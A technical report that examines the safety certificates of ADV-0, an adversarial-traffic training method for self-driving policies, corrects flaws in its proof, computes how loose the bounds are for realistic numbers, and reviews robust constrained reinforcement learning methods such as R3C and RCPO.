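ADV-0 was not the first method to put changed dynamics into a bound on safety cost. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, had simulated robots learn a model of their own dynamics and then train partly on drives generated by that model. For an update from π to π′, their bound says that the true change in cost differs from the model's prediction by at most

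4Δε / (1 − γ), with ε = ε_π ε_m + (γ / (1 − γ)) × (ε_π² + 2 ε_π ε_m)

Here ε_π is the largest TV distance between the two policies, ε_m is the largest TV distance between the true and modelled dynamics, and Δ measures how much the model's cost estimate can change in one step.

If the policy stays the same, ε_π is zero and the error term disappears, however inaccurate the model is. This is possible because the robots keep acting in the true environment, so the algorithm can measure J_C(π) there and the bound only has to cover the next update. A car that has only driven in simulation has no such measurement, so its bound must include the full error in the dynamics.

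The practical algorithm of Zanger and colleagues replaces the maxima with averages, uses Pinsker's inequality to move from TV to KL, and updates the policy with CPO. Because the true dynamics are unknown, it trains several neural networks to predict them and estimates the error from how much their predictions differ. Where they differ too much, it mixes in more real data. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, it matched algorithms that don't use a learned model and kept to the cost limits about as well. However, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, which comparing their predictions does not reveal.

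### How ADV-0 generates difficult traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* starts from nine-second recordings of city traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and uses 400 of them for training in the MetaDrive simulator. The traffic prior is DenseTNT, a neural network already trained on such recordings to predict where a vehicle will go next. Given the road map and the traffic at the start of a scene, DenseTNT generates 32 possible trajectories for another vehicle.

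The adversarial traffic generator begins as a copy of this prior. Training then shifts it towards trajectories in which the present policy earns little reward, while a penalty on the KL divergence holds it near the prior. The ideal result has an exact formula:

G*(Y|X) ∝ G_prior(Y|X) × exp(−J(π, Y)/τ)

Y is the other vehicle's trajectory, X is the map and starting traffic, and J(π, Y) is the car's expected reward if the other vehicle follows Y. The temperature τ sets how far the generator may move.

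Suppose the prior gives a 90% chance that a driver makes room and a 10% chance that the driver closes the gap, and the car's expected reward is 50 in the first case and 40 in the second. With τ = 10, the formula raises the probability of a closed gap from 10% to 23%, and the KL divergence from the prior is 0.073. With τ = 5, the probability rises to 45% and the divergence to 0.41. A trajectory with zero probability under the prior keeps zero probability at any value of τ.

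Because simulating the car against all 32 candidates would take too long, ADV-0 compares each candidate trajectory with the car's five most recent drives through the same scene and calculates geometrically where the vehicles would have collided and how far the car would have got. The car in those stored drives cannot react to the new trajectory, but in a check against 12,800 full simulations, the estimates ranked pairs of candidates correctly 80% of the time and identified the most damaging of the 32 in 61% of cases.

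The updates use preference learning, a technique that developers of language models use to train on pairs of better and worse answers. Here each pair consists of two trajectories for the same scene, and the "preferred" one, Y_w, leaves the car with less reward than the other, Y_l. The generator minimises

−log σ( τ × [ log( G_adv(Y_w|X) / G_prior(Y_w|X) ) − log( G_adv(Y_l|X) / G_prior(Y_l|X) ) ] )

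where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the generator makes the damaging trajectory more likely, relative to the prior, than the harmless one. Comparing two trajectories also cancels the normalising constant of G*, which would be impractical to calculate. To avoid learning from noise, ADV-0 uses only pairs whose estimated rewards differ by more than 5 and whose paths are more than two metres apart.

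The generator trains for one round after every five policy updates, always against the car's latest behaviour. Between rounds, the policy trains with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in the traffic the generator produces. Once the policy has learned to handle sudden braking, the generator therefore soon produces some other difficulty. After training, 25% of the generator's trajectories belonged to rare types of movement, compared with 14% when ADV-0 selected damaging trajectories from the unaltered prior.

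The paper also proves that an idealised version of this contest converges to a unique equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The proof assumes that both sides optimise exactly, but the safety certificate does not depend on the proof.

### The certificate and its proof

Theorem B.8 says that if the policy satisfies J_C(π, P_adv) ≤ d in the adversarial traffic, then in real traffic

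J_C(π, P_real) ≤ d + (γ C_max √2 / (1 − γ)²) × √( E_X[ KL(G_adv(·|X) ‖ G_prior(·|X)) ] )

The proof has four steps:

1. It applies the simulation lemma, with the adversarial traffic as P and real traffic as P′.
2. It moves from dynamics to trajectories. The next state follows from the present state, the car's action and the other vehicles' trajectory Y, so all the randomness in the dynamics comes from Y. The proof concludes that the dynamics differ by no more than the generators that produce Y.
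3. It puts the traffic prior in place of real traffic.
4. It applies Pinsker's inequality, which turns 2 × TV into √2 × √KL.

The result is attractive because engineers don't have to measure any of its terms on a road. Both generators are neural networks on the engineers' own computers, so the engineers can estimate the KL divergence between them by sampling.

The paper describes the theorem as an extension of Corollary 2, and the theorem's margin looks like the one in Proposition 2 of Achiam and colleagues, with C_max in place of ε_C. But the arguments differ, because Corollary 2 relies on the dynamics staying the same. C_max also makes the bound weaker, because it is 1 for any collision cost, whereas ε_C shrinks when two policies behave alike and was 0.004 in the earlier merging example.

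### When real traffic differs from the prior

The third step of the proof assumes that the traffic prior is a "high-fidelity approximation" of real traffic, then treats the two as identical. A remark after the paper's companion theorem on reward goes further, saying that real traffic may be any distribution in the trust region, which is the set of traffic distributions within a chosen KL divergence of the prior.

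The merging example shows that this cannot be right as stated. Suppose the prior is the simulator, in which 90% of drivers make room, and the adversary equals the prior. The policy's collision rate is 1%, so it meets a limit of d = 0.01. The KL divergence between adversary and prior is zero, which makes the theorem's margin zero, so the cost in real traffic should be at most 0.01. But if 80% of real drivers make room, the collision rate is 2%, which violates the bound even though real traffic is only 0.044 from the prior in KL divergence, well inside any trust region of useful size.

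The repair is the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route:

TV(real, adversary) ≤ TV(real, prior) + TV(prior, adversary)

The theorem keeps only the last term. A correct version adds (2γ C_max / (1 − γ)²) × TV(real, prior) to the margin. If we know only that real traffic lies within a KL divergence r of the prior, Pinsker's inequality bounds this added term by (γ C_max √2 / (1 − γ)²) × √r. When the adversary is also at distance r, the margin is twice what the theorem states. Engineers cannot calculate the added term from their own two networks.

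Under the corrected bound, the simplest way to shrink the margin is to remove the adversary. A policy that keeps its cost at d in the prior's traffic needs a margin only for the distance between real traffic and the prior, while one that keeps its cost at d in adversarial traffic also needs a margin for the distance between the adversary and the prior. Adversarial training may still make the car safer, since a policy that copes with hostile drivers will probably do better among ordinary ones. To include that benefit in a certificate, engineers could train against the adversary, measure the policy's cost in the prior's traffic and use that cost as the starting point for the bound.

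A proof could also use the adversary directly. If the adversary produced the highest-cost traffic in the trust region, and real traffic lay inside that region, the real cost could not exceed the adversarial cost and no margin would be needed. Theorem B.8 does not use this argument, and ADV-0 would not meet the first condition. Its adversary lowers the car's total reward, which includes progress and speed, so it sometimes only makes the car stall. In a test of single attacks, trajectories chosen using ADV-0's estimate caused crashes in 51% of scenes, compared with 57% for trajectories chosen only to cause collisions.

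### One trajectory per drive

The simulation lemma compares the probabilities of the next state at every step. The proof applies it as though the generator drew a new trajectory for the other vehicle at every step. But in ADV-0, the generator draws one trajectory before the drive begins, and the vehicle follows it to the end.

The difference matters because the first part of a trajectory helps predict the rest. Suppose that under both the prior and the adversary, 1% of drivers speed up when the car signals. Half of these drivers then brake under the prior, and none do under the adversary. The two generators are 0.005 apart in TV. But once the car has seen a driver speed up, the probability that the driver then brakes differs by 0.5 between them. The proof uses 0.005 at that step too, so its claim about single steps is false.

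The conclusion survives, and a simpler argument even improves it. If chance enters the traffic only once, through the choice of Y, there is no need to add up the steps. The expected cost of a whole drive, given Y, lies between 0 and C_max/(1 − γ). Averaging it over two distributions of Y gives results that differ by at most TV times that range:

J_C(π, P_real) ≤ J_C(π, P_adv) + (C_max / (1 − γ)) × E_X[ TV(G_real, G_adv) ]

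This has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) instead of two. If real traffic matches the prior, the margin is smaller than the one in Theorem B.8 by a factor of 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 at γ = 0.99.

This version of the bound assumes that the other vehicle's path is fixed before the car does anything, so the other driver never responds to the car. In a real merge, a lorry driver may slow down only after seeing the car's indicator, and may speed up if the car hesitates. To include such drivers, Y would have to represent a rule for responding to the car instead of a path, and the KL divergence between two path generators does not measure the difference between two such rules.

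The distance between whole trajectories is also much harder to keep small than the distance at one step. Dann and colleagues rank keeping it small as the strictest of several standards for a simulator, and consider this infeasible in large or continuous state spaces. If the prior's predictions were off by a total variation distance of 0.05 at each of the 90 steps in a nine-second scene, the overlap between the distributions of predicted and real trajectories could fall to 1%.

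### Whether the policy meets the limit in training

Theorem B.8 assumes that the policy's expected cost against the adversary is at most d. ADV-0 can train a policy with any of six reinforcement learning algorithms. Four of them (GRPO, PPO, SAC and TD3) have no cost limit, while PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag use Lagrangian training with limits of 0.4 and 0.3, respectively.

On 100 scenes unseen in training, the average cost against the adversary was 0.67 with PPO-Lag and 0.54 with SAC-Lag, both well above their limits. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* does not say whether these averages are discounted. If they are not, the discounted costs would be lower, but within the limits only if the violations typically came more than five or six seconds into a nine-second scene. SAC-Lag's average was 0.40 even when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

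None of this contradicts the theorem, which covers only policies whose cost is at most d. Engineers could replace d with the measured cost, which would give a valid but higher bound. But the experiments include no policy to which the guarantee applies with the limit used in training.

The theorem also doesn't match the training traffic, because its margin uses the generator's KL divergence while the policy trains on trajectories selected from the generator's output. For each adversarial drive, ADV-0 takes 32 candidates and strongly favours the most damaging. At its temperature of 0.1, a difference of 1 in estimated reward makes the candidate with the lower reward about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. If the candidates were independent and ADV-0 always took the worst, this selection alone would put the training traffic at a KL divergence of ln 32 − 31/32 ≈ 2.5 from the generator. Pinsker's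 inequality gives no useful bound once the divergence reaches 2. Measuring the policy's cost on unselected trajectories from the generator would avoid the problem.

### Traffic that the prior cannot generate

The appendix on theory presents the theory as a guide to what training should optimise and why, and the algorithm as a workable approximation. The algorithm selects from 32 candidates instead of sampling from the ideal distribution, and rough reward estimates are good enough as long as they rank the candidates correctly. Training penalises KL directly, which also limits the square root of KL in the theorem, but it does not minimise the bound itself.

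This is a reasonable defence of ADV-0 as a training method but an incomplete defence of the certificate, because a proved bound requires its conditions to hold, not just to be approached. The discussion does not mention the missing distance between real traffic and the prior, the single draw of each trajectory, or the policies that exceed their limits.

ADV-0 does address traffic that the prior doesn't cover. It calls the assumption that real traffic stays within the trust region "a necessary condition for data-driven simulation approaches". This is somewhat persuasive, because no method that learns traffic from recordings can predict much about behaviour that the recordings give no hint of, and ADV-0 at least states where its guarantee stops.

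If real traffic includes behaviour that the prior cannot produce, the KL divergence is infinite, so even one such driver in a million puts real traffic outside every trust region. Total variation, by contrast, stays small when such behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of drives contain such behaviour, real traffic otherwise matches the prior, and a collision ends the drive. In the version of the bound with one trajectory per drive, that behaviour can then add at most 0.01 to the expected cost. A certificate in this form could cover unforeseen drivers, but the 1% would have to come from a source other than the prior.

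## How tight is the bound for realistic numbers?

A correct certificate is useless to engineers if its bound is vacuous, meaning no lower than the largest value the quantity could take. For example, if no drive can cost more than 100, a proof that the expected cost is at most 7,000 adds no information. The figures below are new calculations from the published formulas and settings, not results that the papers report.

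### ADV-0's certificate in numbers

Theorem B.8 adds γ C_max √2 / (1 − γ)² × √KL to the cost limit d. ADV-0 uses γ = 0.99 with all its learning algorithms, and a safety violation costs 1, so the coefficient is

0.99 × 1 × 1.414 / 0.01² ≈ 14,000

The largest possible expected cost, as before, is 100.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports a "KL drift" of 0.27 after 2 million training steps. If that is the KL divergence in the theorem, the margin is 14,000 × √0.27 ≈ 7,300, or 73 times the largest possible cost.

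The paper's drift is probably a different quantity from the theorem's KL. The paper doesn't define drift, and it lists 0.18 for a version of ADV-0 that never alters its generator and 0.11 for CAT, an earlier method that only selects trajectories from a fixed prior. In both cases the generator is the prior, so the theorem's KL would be zero. The value 0.27 is therefore only an illustration here.

The conclusion does not depend on it. Setting the margin equal to the largest possible cost and solving for KL gives

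KL = (1 − γ)² / (2γ²) ≈ 0.00005

Above this value, the bound is vacuous even if d is zero. If 90% of drivers make room under the prior, the adversary can lower that share to about 89.7% before the certificate becomes vacuous. If a violation ends the drive, the total cost cannot exceed 1, and the threshold drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Lowering the discount factor tightens the bound, but mainly by giving almost no weight to most of the drive. At γ = 0.9 the coefficient is 127 and the largest possible cost is 10. A KL of 0.27 then gives a margin of 66, so the bound is still vacuous, although the KL threshold for a non-vacuous bound rises to about 0.006. With ten steps a second, a collision five seconds into the merge would be weighted by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

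If the simulator instead took one step per second, γ = 0.9 would discount the future about as fast as 0.99 does now, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. The coefficient would then fall from 14,000 to 127, even though the traffic and the KL divergence between whole trajectories would not change. Most of the margin therefore comes from the way steps are counted in the proof.

### CPO's allowance in numbers

Proposition 2 allows CPO to exceed its limit by √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)² after an update. With γ = 0.99, a trust-region radius around the policy of δ = 0.01 and an advantage term ε_C of 1, this is

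0.1414 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400

If the cost per step is at most 1, the expected cost cannot exceed 100, so this bound is vacuous too. It is also vacuous at γ = 0.9, where the allowance is 12.7 and the maximum expected cost is 10.

Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the allowance to about 5,600 for the same ε_C. Their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. In the task where a point robot gathered apples among eight bombs, a run lasted 15 steps and each bomb cost 1, so no run could cost more than 8. CPO kept the cost almost exactly at its limit of 0.1, so its updates were far from the worst the theory allows.

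An ε_C of 1 is pessimistic when the new policy resembles the old one. In the earlier merging example ε_C was 0.004, which would give an allowance of 5.6 at γ = 0.99. That is well below 100 but still above 1, the maximum total cost of a drive that ends at the first collision.

Reducing the allowance to 10 at γ = 0.995 and ε_C = 1 would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, some 300,000 times smaller than the value used. Steps in the policy's parameters would be about 560 times shorter, so training would take many more updates.

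### A tighter bound for one trajectory per drive

The earlier bound for a single trajectory per drive gives ADV-0 a far smaller margin. If B, the largest total cost of a drive, replaces C_max/(1 − γ) and Pinsker's inequality converts TV to KL, the bound becomes

J_C(π, P_real) − J_C(π, P_train) ≤ B × TV ≤ B × √(KL/2)

This is the scenario-level bound. With many recorded scenes, TV and KL are averages over the scenes. If a collision costs 1 and ends the drive, B is 1, and a KL of 0.27 gives a margin of √0.135 ≈ 0.37. Three changes account for the difference from Theorem B.8:

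| Form of the bound | Margin at KL = 0.27 |
|---|---|
| Theorem B.8 | 7,275 |
| Use the range of the future cost, not twice its maximum | 3,638 |
| Count one draw per drive, not one per step | 36.7 |
| Cap the total cost of a drive at 1 | 0.37 |

The first change removes a factor of 2 that is unnecessary for costs. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses the smaller constant for its costs. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which concerns moving driving policies from simulators to real vehicles, keeps the factor of 2 for rewards, which can be negative.

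The last change depends on the rules of the simulation. In ADV-0's environment, as the paper describes it, a crash or leaving the road ends the drive. Yet PlanTF, a motion planner tested before adversarial training, had an average cost of 1.24 against ADV-0's adversary. The average could not exceed 1 if every drive ended at its first violation and each violation cost 1, so some of the tests must have counted costs differently. If a violation could occur at each of the 90 steps in a nine-second scene, B would be about 60 and the margin about 22.

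Even 0.37 gives a poor guarantee. Adding it to ADV-0's cost limits of 0.3 and 0.4 gives certified costs of 0.67 and 0.77. But ADV-0's two constrained policies exceeded those limits, with measured costs of 0.54 and 0.67. Adding 0.37 to these gives 0.91 and 1.04, and the second is again vacuous. All of this also assumes that real traffic matches the traffic prior.

ADV-0's selection of damaging trajectories makes matters worse, because it could put the training traffic at a KL of about 2.5 from the generator, where Pinsker's inequality is vacuous. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives an alternative for such large divergences, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

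TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

At 2.5 it gives 0.96. This is technically not vacuous, but nobody would put a car on the road because of it.

### What a margin of one in a million requires

Suppose engineers want the move to real traffic to add at most one collision per million drives. With B = 1, Pinsker's inequality guarantees this only if √(KL/2) ≤ 10⁻⁶, so KL must be at most 2 × 10⁻¹². Theorem B.8 would require KL to be at most about 5 × 10⁻²¹.

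If 90% of drivers make room, a KL of 2 × 10⁻¹² corresponds to an error of about 0.00006 percentage points in that share. Estimating the share with a standard error that small would take about 250 billion observed merges.

This requirement is so severe partly because Pinsker's inequality ignores how rare crashes are. For a collision limit, only two outcomes matter, crash and no crash. Grouping trajectories by outcome can never increase the KL divergence, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses this kind of reduction to two outcomes. If q is the crash rate in training and p the crash rate on the road, then

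q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(training‖road)

No formula solves this for p, but a computer can find the largest p that satisfies it. The resulting bound is never looser than Pinsker's inequality and is much tighter at low rates (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025). If the car never crashes in training, the left-hand side is −ln(1 − p), which is close to p. A KL of 10⁻⁶ is then small enough to keep p below 10⁻⁶, and this is half a million times the KL that Pinsker's inequality requires.

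| Crash rate in training | Largest KL that keeps the increase to one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in a million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 in 10 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹² |

The certificate is therefore much stronger for a policy that is already very safe in training. The gain almost disappears in the last row, which has ADV-0's limit of 0.3. At a KL of 0.27, the two-outcome inequality lowers the certified rate only from 0.67 to 0.66.

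The conditions in even the first row are hard to meet. A KL of 10⁻⁶ allows an error of only about 0.04 percentage points in the share of drivers who make room. The true crash rate in training must also be zero, which a finite number of crash-free drives does not establish.

### Why no general bound does much better

Suppose a van reversing along the hard shoulder never appears in training, but appears in 1% of drives on the road and always causes a crash. The other 99% of drives follow the training distribution, under which the car never crashes. The crash rate therefore rises from 0 in training to 0.01 on the road.

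The TV between training and the road is also 0.01, so the scenario-level bound is exact. Any smaller bound based only on the TV and the range of the cost would be false here. As with the drivers who accelerate to shut out the merging car, KL(road‖training) is infinite, while KL(training‖road) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01.

ADV-0's theorem uses KL(training‖road), which is finite here, but training data alone cannot determine its value because the 0.99 describes road traffic. If the event appeared in one training drive per million, KL(road‖training) would fall from infinity to about 0.08, which is one reason to include a wide range of behaviour in training.

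The bounds can also be compared on the earlier merging example, where the share of drivers who make room falls from 90% to 80% and the car hits a tenth of those who refuse. The figures use KL(training‖road) and, for Theorem B.8, γ = 0.99:

| | Fewer drivers make room | New event in 1% of drives |
|---|---|---|
| Actual increase in crash rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two-outcome inequality | 0.054 | 0.01 |
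| TV × range of cost | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Pinsker's inequality | 0.135 | 0.071 |
| Theorem B.8 | 2,700 | 1,400 |

In the merging example, the TV bound is ten times too high because the car copes with nine out of ten refusals. Tightening the bound would require evidence about how this policy handles refusals, which measuring the traffic alone can't provide.

No general replacement for Pinsker's inequality avoids the tiny KL values either. *On f-Divergences* (2018) points out that the inequality's constant is optimal and that, for small distances, the smallest possible KL grows with the square of the TV. For example, if the crash rate is 50% in training and 50.0001% on the road, the KL can be as low as 2 × 10⁻¹², and the added risk is exactly one in a million.

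The scenario-level bound does not cover drivers who react to the car step by step. The usual tool for them is the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr describe as "becoming vacuous" at the large discount factors common in reinforcement learning. At γ = 0.99 and a cost of up to 1 per step, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, and the lemma's bound reaches roughly that value once the TV distance per step is about 0.01. Lobel and Parr's tighter bound is 50 at that distance. At a TV distance of 0.05, their bound is 83, while the standard lemma gives 495.

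If a collision ends the drive, a step-by-step bound can be lower still. If traffic differs from the simulation by at most a given TV at every step, the crash probability over 90 steps can rise by at most 1 − (1 − TV)⁹⁰. For a TV of 0.01, this is about 60 percentage points. Limiting the increase to one in a million would require a TV of about 10⁻⁸ per step.

Dann and colleagues conclude from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements must come from the training objective and not from tighter analysis. This is right if the assumptions stay the same. But adding two facts about ADV-0's simulation, that there is a single draw and that the drive ends at a violation, reduced its margin by a factor of 9,900 without any change to the training.

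### What a loose bound is still good for

Researchers can use a bound to choose what to train on, even if its value is too high to certify anything. *Sim2Real-AD* does this with a bound on how much a policy's performance can change when its observations change. The bound grows with the total variation distance between training and real observations. The paper uses this to justify a second phase of training, on generated observations intended to reduce that distance. This justification relies only on the bound being lower when the distance is smaller, so the bound's exact value doesn't matter.

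The size of the coefficients is a much worse guide. ADV-0's companion theorem on reward has a similar margin, and because arriving at the destination earns 10 in a single step, its coefficient on √KL is at least 140,000. In practice, ADV-0 penalizes its generator by 0.05 units of reward per unit of KL. If a designer used the theorem's coefficient as the penalty for moving away from the prior, the generator would never move, since a typical drive earned less than 60. The size of the penalty therefore has to be chosen by experiment.

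The formulas also show designers which improvements help most. Reducing the KL divergence to a quarter only halves the margin, whereas lowering the crash rate in training from 3 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 allows a KL divergence about 200 times larger for the same one-in-a-million margin. If the main danger is behaviour missing from training, designers need to estimate the share of drives that contain it.

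None of these distances distinguishes a more dangerous road from a safer one. If 95% of real drivers made room instead of 90%, the crash rate in the merging example would fall by half, but the TV would be 0.05 and the scenario-level bound would still add a margin of 0.05. In the analysis in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, the gap between simulator and reality increases the amount of data needed only when the simulator is optimistic. A simulator whose drivers are somewhat too aggressive may therefore be more useful than one would expect from its distance to real traffic.

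## How can training allow for dynamics that are not known exactly?

The bounds for changed traffic add margins after training, but for realistic numbers these margins are too large to be useful. Engineers can instead account for the uncertainty during training, so that the policy learns to be careful where the simulator may be wrong. Robust methods require the policy to meet the cost limit under all dynamics in an uncertainty set. A more recent method, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the cost wherever several simulators predict different outcomes.

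### A limit for every dynamics in a set

A robust CMDP replaces the single dynamics P with an uncertainty set U:

maximise min J(π, P) over all policies π, subject to max J_C(π, P) ≤ d

Both the minimum and the maximum run over all P in U. If the real road's dynamics are in U, the expected cost there is at most d, with no added margin.

In the merging example, the set of all dynamics within a KL divergence of about 0.044 from the simulator includes traffic in which 80% of drivers make room instead of 90%. The policy's worst-case collision rate over this set is 2%. If the limit is 1%, training has to find a more careful policy, whose certified collision rate is 1% when 80% of drivers make room. ADV-0's certificate (Theorem B.8) adds a margin of thousands for a change of this size.

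Nearly all robust methods assume that the set is rectangular. This means that the worst next-state probabilities can be picked separately for every combination of state and action, with no link between the choices. The worst-case cost then follows a one-step recursion:

V(s) = E[ C(s, a) + γ max Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) ], with a drawn from π

Here p ranges over the next-state distributions that U allows after action a in state s, so a program can work out the worst case one state at a time. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) points out that without rectangularity, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard even when there is no cost limit.

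### Why a price on cost may no longer work

The dynamics that are worst for reward may not be worst for cost. A merging car makes the least progress in a solid queue, where it waits at the end of the slip road without crashing. It crashes most often among fast drivers who close gaps at the last moment. A robust CMDP accounts for both worst cases, even though they don't occur together on any single road.

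This undermines Lagrangian training, which looks for a weight ν on cost at which the best policy also meets the cost limit. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) explain in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* that the worst case for reward and the worst case for cost cannot be combined into one adversary, so reward minus ν times cost no longer describes a single decision problem.

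Scoring policies by their reward minus a fixed penalty weight times their risk can miss the best policy that meets a risk limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the car has three policies. A timid one has a reward of 0 and a risk of 0, a moderate one has a reward of 4 and a risk of 0.01, and a bold one has a reward of 10 and a risk of 0.02. The bold policy scores highest at any weight below 500, and the timid one does at any weight above 500. The moderate policy never scores highest, although it has the most reward of the policies that meet the limit.

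In an ordinary CMDP this does no harm. The car could toss a coin before each drive to decide whether to be bold, for an average reward of 5 and an average cost of 0.01. A policy that uses only the current state can match those averages by randomising its actions, but the right action probabilities depend on P. When P can be anything in a set, there may be no single policy of this kind that matches the coin toss for every P, and the gap remains.

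*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) introduced R3C, one of the first deep-learning methods for this problem, which penalizes constraint violations. Simulated robots acted in a standard simulator, while three altered versions, with a longer pole for example, also computed the next state. The algorithm used the lowest resulting estimate of future reward and the highest estimate of future cost, the quantity that the constraint limits.

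On six tasks with altered dynamics that the robots had not trained on, R3C reduced the average excess over the cost limit from 0.18 to 0.10 with one learning algorithm and from 0.19 to 0.10 with another. Average reward also rose, from 673 to 734 and from 599 to 752. But the limits were only 0.1 or 0.115 in the four tasks the paper describes in detail, so an excess of 0.10 is still large.

### Robust Constrained Policy Optimization

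In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) extend CPO to uncertainty sets. Their algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), does not use penalty weights to enforce the constraint. They write the constraint as a minimum on a useful quantity, which this report restates as a maximum on cost.

The extension rests on a short argument. Suppose an update replaces π with π′, and let P_w be the worst dynamics for π′. The worst-case cost of π is at least its cost under P_w, so

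max J_C(π′, P) − max J_C(π, P) ≤ J_C(π′, P_w) − J_C(π, P_w)

Both costs on the right use the same dynamics, so Corollary 2 of Achiam and colleagues applies. The difficulty is that P_w depends on the new policy, which the algorithm has not chosen yet. RCPO uses the worst dynamics for the current policy instead, and relies on small updates to keep the two close. Each update has three steps:

1. It searches the set for the dynamics that give the current policy the least reward and, separately, for those that give it the highest cost. The search changes the dynamics a little at a time in the harmful direction and moves them back into the set whenever they leave it.
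2. It drives under the dynamics that are worst for reward and takes the step that most improves predicted reward, within a trust region of radius δ around the current policy. It ignores cost at this stage.
3. It drives under the dynamics that are worst for cost. If the predicted cost of the new policy exceeds d, it moves to the nearest policy, measured by KL divergence, that meets the limit. This is the projection.

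For large problems, one way to describe the altered dynamics is to multiply each next-state probability in the simulator by an exponential weight. ADV-0's ideal traffic generator has the same form. In both cases, an event with zero probability in the simulator still has zero probability after the weighting.

The earlier two-parameter example shows how the projection differs from CPO's update. The first parameter makes the car bolder, the second makes it faster on an empty slip road, and the policy's cost is 0.1 below its limit. RCPO first steps to (0.141, 0.141), which would exceed the cost limit, so the projection moves it to (0.1, 0.141). The predicted reward gain is 0.241, compared with 0.273 for CPO, because RCPO does not use the distance saved by the projection to increase speed further.

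If the policy starts 0.3 above the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that still leaves it 0.1 above. RCPO goes to (−0.3, 0.141), which meets the limit in one update. But that point is 0.33 from the current policy, outside the trust region's radius of 0.2, so the predictions behind the step are less reliable. A second theorem, for policies that start above the limit, therefore allows a larger error the further above it they start.

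### What Theorem 4.3 guarantees

If the current policy meets the robust limit, Theorem 4.3 bounds the worst-case cost after the update:

max J_C(π_{k+1}, P) ≤ d + e + (M / (1 − γ)) × (3L + 2γ ε_C / (1 − γ)) × √(δ/2)

The term e is the error in finding the worst dynamics. L equals √|A| / (1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of possible actions. ε_C is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, as in CPO, but measured under its own worst dynamics. M is the largest factor by which the current policy's frequency of visiting a state can differ between two dynamics in the set. The limit on how far worst-case reward can fall is similar, but has 2L in place of 3L and leaves out e.

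The bound has no term for the distance between simulator and road, because the set is supposed to contain the road's dynamics. Its margin is still far larger than the largest possible cost, which is 100. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, ε_C = 1 and only two actions, the margin is about 300,000 × M, where M is at least 1. CPO's margin for the same values was about 1,400, and nearly all of the increase comes from L.

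A simpler argument gives a much smaller margin. The future cost after any action lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so changing the action probabilities by TV changes the expected cost by at most TV/(1 − γ) per step. Adding this up over the drive gives M × √(δ/2) / (1 − γ)², or about 700 × M here. This margin is still vacuous, but it holds for any policy within δ of one that meets the limit, whether or not the algorithm projects it. Theorem 4.3 therefore does not show that the projection lowers cost.

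Two of the constants, L and M, also fit driving badly. L is infinite because a car can choose from infinitely many steering angles. Sun and colleagues guarantee a finite M only if every state is a possible starting state, but a merge starts on the slip road, so a state partway through a collision is not a possible starting state.

The term e matters most in practice. For small problems with finitely many states, the search can find the worst dynamics almost exactly. With neural networks, it may settle on dynamics that are not the worst, and the policy then meets the limit under those dynamics but may not under worse ones. The theorem assumes a value for e without giving a way to measure it.

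### Tests on small problems

Sun and colleagues tested RCPO on three small problems with KL uncertainty sets, averaging results over five runs. They compared it with PCPO, which uses the same kind of projection but optimizes only for the simulator's dynamics, and with RVI, which optimizes for the worst-case dynamics but has no constraint.

| Task | Radius of the set | Constraint | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
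| Gambler: bet on coin tosses until the balance reaches 0 or 16 | 0.1 | Only RCPO met it | RCPO close to RVI |
| N-chain: move along 40 nodes, slipping the wrong way 10% of the time | 0.15 | All three met it | PCPO settled on a worse policy |
| Frozen Lake: cross a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes | 0.1 | Only RCPO met it | RCPO higher than PCPO |

The sets were fairly wide. The gambler's coin lands heads 60% of the time in the simulator, and a radius of 0.1 allows that to fall to about 38%. RCPO's reward in this task was close to the best that any robust policy could earn without a constraint, so the constraint reduced its reward only slightly.

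The fourth test was Point Gather, a task from the CPO experiments. With Gaussian noise added to the simulation, RCPO stayed within its constraint limit and got far more reward than CPO and PCPO. This shows that the method works with neural networks. However, random noise is a milder test than the worst dynamics in a set, and the paper gives no radius for this task. None of the four tests involves driving or other agents that react to the robot.

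### How much data and memory a robust policy needs

RCPO's theorem does not bound how many simulated steps the algorithm needs. Ganguly and Ghosh prove such a bound for a different algorithm, which works backwards from the last step of the task. For TV sets, the number of samples that suffices is of the order of

|S| |A| H⁵ / ε²

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps and ε is the tolerated error in both reward and constraint. A merge of 90 steps has an H⁵ of about 6 billion. With a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to 6 × 10¹³ samples for every combination of state and action, before a constant and a logarithm. The true requirement may be much lower, since nobody has proved a matching lower bound.

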